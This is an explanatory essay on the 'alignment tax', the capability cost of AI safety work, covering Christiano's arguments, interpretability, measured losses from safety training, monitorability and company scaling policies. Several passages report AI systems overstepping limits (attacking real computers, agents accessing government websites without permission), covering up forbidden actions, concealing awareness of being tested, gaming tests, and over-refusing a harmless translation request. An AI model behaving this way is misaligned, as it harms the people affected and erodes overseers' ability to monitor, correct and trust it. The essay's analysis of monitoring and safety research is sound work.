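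The *Alignment Newsletter* said that joint training took the "oomph" out of the dilemma. One reader of *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* objected that finding a scheme that does its job while remaining competitive was as hard as alignment itself. That objection seems fair, because joint training, the third option, works only if the question-answerer reports honestly, which Christiano had assumed.

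Other readers asked whether language models would have goals at all. Kokotajlo suggested that predicting text might require a model to simulate the person writing it, and that the simulated person might eventually realise what was going on and play along. Another commenter argued that competition would push a developer to accept goals if preventing them meant giving up, say, more than 20% of the system's performance. If goals were merely an accident of training, a careful developer could remove them with little loss and without falling behind.

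Kokotajlo soon accepted that his dilemma wouldn't arise if the leading systems had no goals of their own. He later added that this had "probably" turned out to be true enough of models trained only to predict text, and that he should have doubted it less. Companies now start building their best systems with this kind of training, but then train them heavily by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, which is closer to the video games in his original example.

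### What a model already knows

Training Christiano's question-answerer became the main problem at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he founded in 2021. Its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security cameras will show after each plan it considers. If a plan would let a thief take the diamond and stick a photograph of it in front of a camera, the AI might work out that the diamond would be gone and still correctly predict a reassuring picture. The problem is how to train a "reporter" that will tell people what the AI knows about the diamond.

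Training the reporter on questions that people can already answer isn't enough. One reporter might say what the AI knows, while another might say what a person looking at the cameras would believe. They would give the same answers throughout training and disagree only when the cameras were misleading, which is when people would most need the truth.

The Center's method was to suggest a training strategy and then look for any plausible situation in which it would fail. One suggestion was to use AI to help people do science until they understood the world well enough to judge the answers themselves. The objection was that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, may be a more efficient way to discover things than science. The AI would then know things that people did not yet understand.

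This is better evidence than the distillation step in amplification. A developer with no rivals could wait for science to catch up, or use only AI that relied on ideas people already understood. Both options would be slow, but not unsafe for the reason the report gives. The objection is decisive only if somebody will use the more advanced AI in the meantime.

In an interview with Filan the same year, Christiano explained why he expected people to use AI even if it worried them. If AI is a very efficient way of getting things done and nothing else comes close, they have no good way to opt out, and he thought this could be a very hard coordination problem. His argument covered everyone who might delegate work to AI, including companies that don't develop it. Even if there were only one AI developer, its competing customers would each want the fastest system.

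In its later work, the Center seeks mathematical explanations of how networks behave. In 2025 Eric Neyman, a researcher there, described the goal as competing with sampling. A developer can estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. The Center wants a method that works from the network's internal structure instead and is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation.

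Sampling is particularly bad at finding rare failures. If a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a developer would need about a billion runs to expect to see it once. With an explanation of the network, the developer might learn that the failure is possible before it happens.

The work is at an early stage. In 2026 the Center released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks for researchers to explain, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One network, with 432 parameters, picks out the second-largest of ten numbers. At release, the Center had no explanation of this network that met its own standard.

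In this research, "competing" means competing with sampling, another way of estimating the same number. A developer with no rivals would have the same reason to want a better method. Rivalry between developers matters more to the project's scope. The Center wants a method that can explain whatever networks companies train, using an amount of compute that stays in proportion to the amount used to train them. A lone developer could train only networks it knew how to explain, and might consider a method that worked on those good enough.

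### What any developer would have wanted

Much of this research would be worth doing even if AI developers weren't competing. Amplification, debate and reward modelling all let developers train AI on tasks for which they previously had no good training signal. The methods therefore increase capability, and a company would pay for them even if it had no interest in alignment. Some critics object that practical alignment work speeds up AI development, because customers and investors like systems that behave well.

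Researchers who expect to persuade companies to use their methods will keep those methods cheap, because companies don't like wasting money. An academic whose method makes training five times as expensive may also struggle to test it at all. In a proposal, "competitive" often means little more than "practical".

This explanation is less convincing when researchers reject an option that would be safe but slow. The scientists in the vault example could have had more time, and Kokotajlo's developers could have trained on debates from the start. It also doesn't explain why Christiano was determined to find an aligned version of every powerful technique. Someone who only wanted an efficient and useful method would be content with one.

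The reasons researchers gave don't show what they would have done without competition. Christiano might have chosen a similar topic in a world with a single developer, because he found it interesting or because he expected that developer to be impatient. Expecting a race didn't determine the choice either, since MIRI also expected one and was content with a narrower AI. Competition best explains why these researchers ruled out the options they did, but several causes could have led them to the ones they kept.

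### The turn to research that pays off sooner

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside neural networks, has recently changed direction. Competition might seem the obvious cause, since many interpretability researchers work for competing companies.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December how the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had changed. For years the team had mainly aimed to understand fully how networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing what models are thinking.

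One reason was that models were becoming harder to monitor from the outside. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, but they learn less from it if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic had found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considered it more urgent to develop monitors that look directly at a model's internal activity.

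Another reason was that Claude and other models had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation had influenced it, and interpretability tools are well suited to those questions.

Anthropic already had one tool of this kind, which translates a network's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One model turns a snapshot of the network's activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which encourages the first model to put useful information into the text. In checks before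 the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

Lindsey's reasons concern what the models do and how well people can monitor them, so they would apply equally to a company with no rivals. Lindsey mentions OpenAI because its models show the same problem, and doesn't use its progress as an argument for hurrying. Competition may well be responsible for the urgency, because companies in a race release more capable models sooner and leave researchers less time. But the team's case for the change would be just as good if the models had arrived for some other reason.

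Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a shift away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems that developers must solve for AGI to go well. The team said it would choose problems where it had a comparative advantage and measure progress by experiment. Rivalry might explain why two competing companies reached much the same conclusion within about a year, but both teams may also have found it very hard to understand networks completely.

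## Measured costs of alignment in trained models

Christiano hoped for an overhead of about 10%, and researchers who model AI races assume a tax of some size. In 2021 researchers began to measure the tax on real language models. Most test a model's abilities, train or instruct it to behave better, and test it again. The drop in its scores is the tax, at least in the sense of lost performance.

### Prompts and human feedback

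*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the alignment tax of a very light method, which was to place a 4,600-word prompt before the user's input. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations with an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. The paper tested the prompt on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The comparison was unusually clean because each model was the same with and without the prompt.

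On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores, apparently by confusing them, but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes. That drop is hard to interpret because changing the format of the questions moved the scores much more than the prompt did.

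The prompt also took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models could read at once. Askell and colleagues freed this space by training models to behave as though they had read the prompt. People who compared the two versions preferred the one with the actual prompt about 53% of the time, so saving the space may have reduced quality somewhat.

Researchers at the same company, Anthropic, soon tried a stronger method. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained to be helpful and harmless with the raw models on seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Models with fewer than about ten billion parameters scored lower after this training. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion, did better than the raw models when given no worked examples, and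 equally well when given some.

Bai and colleagues point out that anyone who had tested only small models would have concluded that human feedback makes models worse. They also mention that the large models may have done well because people had given the feedback while talking to models of 52 billion parameters.

The large models' gain from training depended partly on how much help the raw model got in its prompt. When the prompt included worked examples, the raw model matched the trained one. On a coding test, human feedback improved the largest model, but a raw model with a well-written prompt did slightly better. The training seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to use. A rival that knew how to prompt a raw model would have lost little by skipping the training, but most customers don't want to write careful prompts.

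These tests missed a loss of helpfulness from the harmlessness training. People who judged only helpfulness preferred the models trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues thought the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness was real, although it shrank as models grew, and they expected caution to reduce performance somewhat "on the margin".

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found clearer losses and changed their training to reduce them. They trained versions of GPT-3 called InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's. But InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a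 test of common sense (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the drop in the model's score on every test by combining the updates that rewarded answers people liked with updates that, like its original training, made it better at predicting ordinary text. People liked the answers no less, and the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on the reading tests and in translation. A simpler method, penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

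Their figures also give the tax in compute. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computation. Training it to imitate people's answers took another 4.9, and the final reinforcement learning took 60. These two stages added about 1.8%, which would delay a developer by about five days if effective compute grows fourfold a year. That is far less than the nine months Leike gives for turning GPT-3 into a finished assistant, and more compute wouldn't have shortened most of that time.

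Ouyang and colleagues are also the most direct about why the size of the tax matters. They write that a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable", and that a technique with a high tax might not see adoption. This is Christiano's argument, and both he and Leike co-wrote the paper. The paper mentions no rival company, but the argument depends on someone else being free to choose the unaligned model. The researchers measured a tax, gave a competitive reason for wanting it lower, and changed their method. This would be stronger evidence that competition shaped the method if only a company with rivals would want the change, but a monopolist would also prefer a model that hadn't got worse at reading.

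Anthropic's researchers gave broader reasons. Askell and colleagues described a general concern that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones, and Bai and colleagues said people often raised this question. When Bai and colleagues discussed commerce, they worried that companies would keep their alignment data to themselves as a "moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. They thought this could make AI less safe overall and argued that developers should share the data.

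Later studies continued to find some loss of performance from alignment. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback lost some ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained.

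### Reasoning models

By 2025 companies were training models to reason at length before answering, and some did their safety training afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how this safety training affected reasoning. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

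The researchers used two kinds of example. In one, the model thinks at length about why it should refuse. In the other, its entire reasoning is "I should not answer this question!" They then measured the model's average score on three tests, covering competition mathematics, other mathematics and graduate-level science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
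|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| The same, then trained on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| The same, then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model far more capable and far more dangerous. Further training on a thousand short refusals made it safe, but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. One likely cause is that the refusals, which contained very little reasoning, taught the model to reason less on every task.

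An alignment tax is also hard to interpret without the level of safety achieved. The version with long refusals lost about a quarter of a point in reasoning for each point by which harmful answers fell. Moving from that version to the other, which had a near-perfect refusal rate, lowered reasoning by about 0.8 points for each further point. The two versions had different training data, so this isn't a true tradeoff curve, but it suggests that the last gains in safety may reduce reasoning the most per point.

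The tax in training compute was almost nothing. Training on eight graphics processors took ten minutes with the short refusals and fifteen with the long ones. By Leike's measure, though, the tax could be very large, because a model whose score on the easier mathematics test had fallen from 91.6% to 48.8% might not recover it with any practical amount of extra compute while answering.

The size of the effect varied a lot between models. With the long refusals, a model that its developers had trained on DeepSeek's reasoning lost only one point on the science test, though its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. The averages also rest on few questions. The competition test, an American school exam called AIME, has only 30, so the ten points that s1.1-32B lost there with the long refusals amount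 to three questions.

Huang and colleagues did their safety training by simple imitation of examples, and note that their results might not carry over to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, whose two-stage process they followed, did use reinforcement learning, and described its second stage as improving both the model's reasoning and its safety. *Safety Tax* opens with the "race" to build reasoning models, but only as background. Its stated purpose was to check an earlier report that long refusals could make a model safer without harming its reasoning.

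Researchers then proposed many remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning and building safety examples from the output of reasoning models. Huang and colleagues had suspected that safety examples reduce reasoning ability less when they resemble what the model would write anyway, which would explain why the DeepSeek-based model lost so little reasoning ability.

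Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, try to remove the tax during training itself. They define it as

tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it)

Training works in small steps, each of which moves the model's parameters in some direction. If s is the direction that improves safety and r the direction that improves reasoning, a step along s harms reasoning when the two point partly against each other, meaning that their product s·r is negative. When that happens, Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part of s:

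new s = s − (s·r / |r|²) r

If a model had only two parameters and r were (0, 1), an s of (3, −1) would be corrected to (3, 0), which keeps most of the safety improvement. An s of (1, −3) would be corrected to (1, 0), which removes most of the safety improvement along with the harm. To avoid this, the method chooses reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety training. Sun and colleagues report that the method made models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters safer and less prone to refuse harmless requests, without compromising their general reasoning.

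The correction guarantees only that a small enough step won't harm reasoning on the problems used to calculate r. Those problems exclude the ones that safety training harms most, so the loss could remain there. The definition of the tax may also understate it, because the method trains on reasoning and safety together. Suppose a model scores 60 before training and 61 after it, but would have scored 65 if all the training had gone into reasoning. The formula gives a tax of zero, though a rival that skipped the safety training would be four points ahead. The calculation for a single step does use reasoning-only training as the comparison.

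### A check that catches only large losses

AI agents now search for alignment methods and try far more of them than people could, so they need a quick test for lost capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce in small open models. The problems included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The agents' best methods reduced all ten, and beat the best ideas of experienced human researchers on the seven problems people had also worked on.

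Chen and colleagues measured capability by giving each trained model 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. A method failed if the trained model scored below the original model on any test and the uncertainty ranges around the two scores didn't overlap. Some of the human researchers' ideas failed too, and scored zero however much they improved safety.

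The check used so few questions that it would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. General knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics scores did for seven, although one method lost ten points in mathematics. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse" but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

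Any one of these ten drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all of them were. If the methods had no effect on following instructions, the odds of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the ten cases used only five original models, and an original model with a lucky score would make every method tried on it look worse. Still, following instructions is much of what customers pay for, so a ten-point drop could matter commercially. Detecting a three-point drop with the same kind of check would have taken roughly sixteen times as many prompts.

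The check was meant to stop the agents from fixing one fault by making the model useless. For example, a model that can no longer answer anything can't be jailbroken. Any developer would want this check, even one without competitors.

These experiments also relate to another part of the alignment tax, the cost of finding a method. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors that train the models. A human researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for the eight hours that each person could spend on an idea. The comparison isn't equal, though, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas.

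### The monitorability tax

The alignment tax can come from monitoring a model as well as from changing its behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and answers. This works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is really doing, a property researchers call monitorability.

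In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues built tests of monitorability and found that the leading models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore improve monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons longer and reaches the same answers. The extra compute this takes is the monitorability tax.

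Suppose the smaller model costs a quarter as much per word but has to write six times as many words to match the larger one. Each answer then costs 50% more, which is the alignment tax, and customers may wait longer for it. The developer could instead limit the smaller model's thinking to fit the budget, in which case the tax is lower performance. Either way, the tax recurs with every answer, whereas OpenAI paid for InstructGPT's training compute once.

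Alignment may also limit how developers train their models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere, warned that monitorability might be fragile and recommended that developers consider it when deciding how to build their models. If a new training method makes a model more capable but its reasoning less revealing, a developer that follows this advice may have to give up the gain. Competing companies have a reason to make this recommendation together, since a firm that gave up the method alone would fall behind the others.

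Researchers disagree somewhat about whether ordinary training increases the alignment tax. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and, as its title suggests, presents monitorability as something this training can produce without extra effort. If so, monitorability could add nothing to the tax, at least for a while. Guan and colleagues raise the possibility that monitorability will not survive continued scaling. Larger models might, for example, solve more of a problem without writing anything down. Scaling is one of the main ways companies make models more capable, so limiting it to keep the reasoning visible could sacrifice a lot of capability.

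The written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is already less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that reading a model's reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now, and that OpenAI has no promising replacement ready, although it is investing in other methods. If that is right, the monitorability tax will rise as the leading models become more dangerous to leave unmonitored.

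### Why companies' conduct scores don't measure a tax

Another way to look for a tax is to score finished models from different companies on their conduct, for instance by how often they cheat on tasks, and compare those scores with the models' capability.

If behaving well greatly reduced a model's capability, the most honest models should tend to be the weaker ones. Customers would be pleased if the strongest models turned out to be the most honest, since they could have a strong model that rarely cheats.

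Even that result wouldn't show that the tax was zero. Suppose company A's raw model scores 90 on some test of ability, and A gives up 10 points to make it honest. Company B's raw model scores 70, and B releases it unchanged. Customers see an honest model that scores 80 and a dishonest one that scores 70. Conduct and capability appear to go together, even though A's tax was 10 points and B's was zero. A was ahead to begin with, perhaps because it had more chips, better data or cleverer staff.

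Measuring the alignment tax of honesty training requires comparing a company's honest model with the model the same company would have built without that training. Models from different companies also differ in other ways, so comparing them can show that honesty doesn't prevent a company from leading, but not how much further ahead the company would have been without the training.

Conduct scores can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any training method that made a model more aware of being evaluated. Another problem is that a customer who asks for working software doesn't want a program that merely fools the tests, so developers may reduce this kind of cheating for ordinary commercial reasons. Other kinds of safety, such as refusing a paying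 customer's dangerous request, have no such commercial benefit.

### What the measurements can't settle

A proper comparison needs an unaligned version of the same model, which outsiders seldom have access to. Companies usually release only the finished model, so in most academic measurements, researchers add safety training to open models themselves. Even inside a company, a fully unaligned version can be hard to find. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's alignment scores, but the early version had already had some training with alignment in mind. As developers spread alignment through more stages of training, there may be no point at which a model is complete except for its alignment.

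Benchmarks also don't test abilities in proportion to how often customers use them. When OpenAI sorted a large sample of its customers' prompts, almost half asked the model to write something, and only 2.6% asked it to answer a question from a text they had supplied. InstructGPT's losses on SQuAD and DROP, which test that kind of reading, would therefore have affected few customers directly. Most people preferred a model that did what they asked, despite those losses. On that evidence, alignment imposed a tax on some benchmarks but made the model more competitive in the market.

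Benchmarks can also understate what alignment costs a developer, because they don't count the customers who leave when a model refuses a harmless question, or the sales a company loses while it finishes its safety tests. One of Huang and colleagues' example harmful questions asks how to say a swear word in Spanish. Their safest model refused, which counts as a success on their scale, but a translator might well have switched to another company's model.

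The greatest difficulty is with systems that people can't supervise. In all these experiments, somebody could tell good behaviour from bad, either by reading the answer or by using another model to grade it. Bai and colleagues reported that their model gave a confident account of the history of the word "gaol" with small errors that most readers would miss. They warned that once mistakes become subtle enough, people no longer penalise them, and training may then push the model away from what people want.

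A developer in that position could still measure how much capability its safety training removed, but could not be sure that the training had aligned the model. A 2% loss of capability is worth accepting if the method aligns the model, but not if it only teaches the model to look aligned to its graders. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI recognised this limit in 2022, writing that their approach did not directly face problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

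Time may also become a larger part of the tax. The agents in Chen and colleagues' main experiments could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train and could be tested quickly. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers would then need many long runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to get feedback on. A careful developer would then lose most of its time waiting for evidence, a delay that before-and-after test scores don't include.

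## What AI companies do when safety costs them ground

While a careful developer waits for evidence that its model is safe, its rivals keep working, so the developer has to decide how much delay it will accept. Many companies have published policies that settle part of this decision in advance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

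In a typical policy, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes the protections it needs before it develops or releases a model with those abilities. If the protections aren't ready, the company has to wait.

METR began as part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano defended these policies in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought they would make companies hurry to build protections, make a pause more likely if the protections were late, and improve the chances of effective regulation. He wrote that a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce the risk further, but that it would be politically difficult and very costly, and he didn't want it to be the only option. Christiano had spent most of his research career trying to reduce the alignment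 tax, and he was now supporting policies meant to get companies to accept it.

### What the policies allow when a rival is careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, says that if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards against that danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

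The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival's stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a rival's scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the requirement. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk.

That condition makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless company, so if a rival's model already gives that help, OpenAI's refusals protect few people. Loss of control is different, because each company's systems are a separate danger. If two companies each run an independent 10% risk of a catastrophic loss of control, the chance of at least one is 19%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1% while the other's stays at 10%, the combined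 risk falls to about 11%, so a company's caution helps even when its rival doesn't copy it. OpenAI's clause covers both kinds of danger, since its framework includes safeguards against misaligned models as well as malicious users.

Anthropic has changed its policy more than OpenAI has. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and the October 2024 revision committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. However, a footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

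Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, cites a "collective action problem" to explain why the company could no longer promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Christiano made a very similar argument in 2016, but concluded from it that researchers should reduce the competitive disadvantage of safety.

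Some promises still hold whatever competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on what the model will answer, limits on access, and security controls. Other promises apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of the three below concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

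| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it is safe | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
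| A competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise for when it has a clear lead resembles MIRI's old plan, in which the leading project uses its lead to work on safety. Lowering the alignment tax would help most directly through Anthropic's promise to copy a competitor's protection. If researchers lowered the tax on a protection enough and another company adopted it, Anthropic would have to try to follow.

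The table leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the case that worried Christiano. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider doing so. In April 2026, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models are just as risky, it has to publish its comparison with them and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If that argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must both approve.

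Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides whether the argument is good. He thought this left "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One of his goals had been to make companies hurry to build protections. He thinks a policy can do that without being ironclad, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set for itself. Embarrassment probably gets protections built sooner, but it is less likely to hold back a finished model for six months while a competitor sells one.

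Google DeepMind also warned, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that whether it adopted the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers did. It described the protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole. The company published Version 3.0 that September.

### OpenAI slows down

In July 2026 a safety test of OpenAI's models turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework.

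OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also moved work that runs AI-written code into more isolated computer systems, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Automated monitors now check all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff must pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false.

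The monitors use about 20% as much compute as the work they monitor, twice the overhead Christiano had hoped for. If OpenAI monitored all its computing, this would delay the company by about 1.6 months, assuming that effective compute grows fourfold a year. Only part is monitored, so the true delay from monitoring is shorter. The two-week pause delayed the models it covered by about as much as a 5% tax would. OpenAI didn't put a figure on the rest of the delay.

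The money was less important. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of compute to investigate the attack. Its revenue in the previous quarter was $6.7 billion.

The attack made the danger harder to dismiss, though nobody had reduced the alignment tax that summer. When a developer decides whether to accept the tax, its estimate of the danger matters as much as the tax's size. OpenAI also slowed down at an awkward moment. *Slamming on the Brakes* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's 18% revenue growth over the quarter because Anthropic was growing much faster.

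Liu also reports that some people online called the pause marketing. One worried that "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. But OpenAI was short of computing power at the time, and in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service to save capacity. It couldn't sell the compute it used for monitoring, so the monitoring, at least, was more than a gesture.

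The pause also didn't keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, and the company had released it by 11 September. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to revise the rules before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still planning a revision. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

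Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. It paused training of its most advanced models again. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company publicly gave up some speed for safety without an agreement with its rivals, though it is unclear whether it would have waited six months.

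### The people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and left the industry after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon didn't dismiss the companies' safety work as fake, but thought it couldn't withstand the pressure around it. In Coxon's account, researchers saw the dangers clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

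Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Six years earlier, he had graded alignment proposals partly on whether a team could use them without losing its lead. By his account, companies in 2026 had no adequate method to adopt or reject, which was a more basic problem than competitiveness.

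The next month David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he complained that the company's culture of sprinting from launch to launch left too little room for care. Robinson wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

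OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safeguards and slows down when needed. Its conduct in August and September supports that answer. That conduct also fits Robinson's description, since both training pauses followed failures, whereas a nuclear plant's operators are supposed to show that it is safe before they turn it on.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. Whether this would help depends on what those people achieve by staying. If they left, a company could find it harder to hire and would lose the reassurance that careful people are in charge. But their departure would also leave decisions to colleagues who worry less. In a race, the least worried developer determines how cautious the others can be, so departures from one company could make all of them less careful. Hubinger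 could argue that he does more good inside Anthropic, and Coxon could reply that safety staff at every company say the same.

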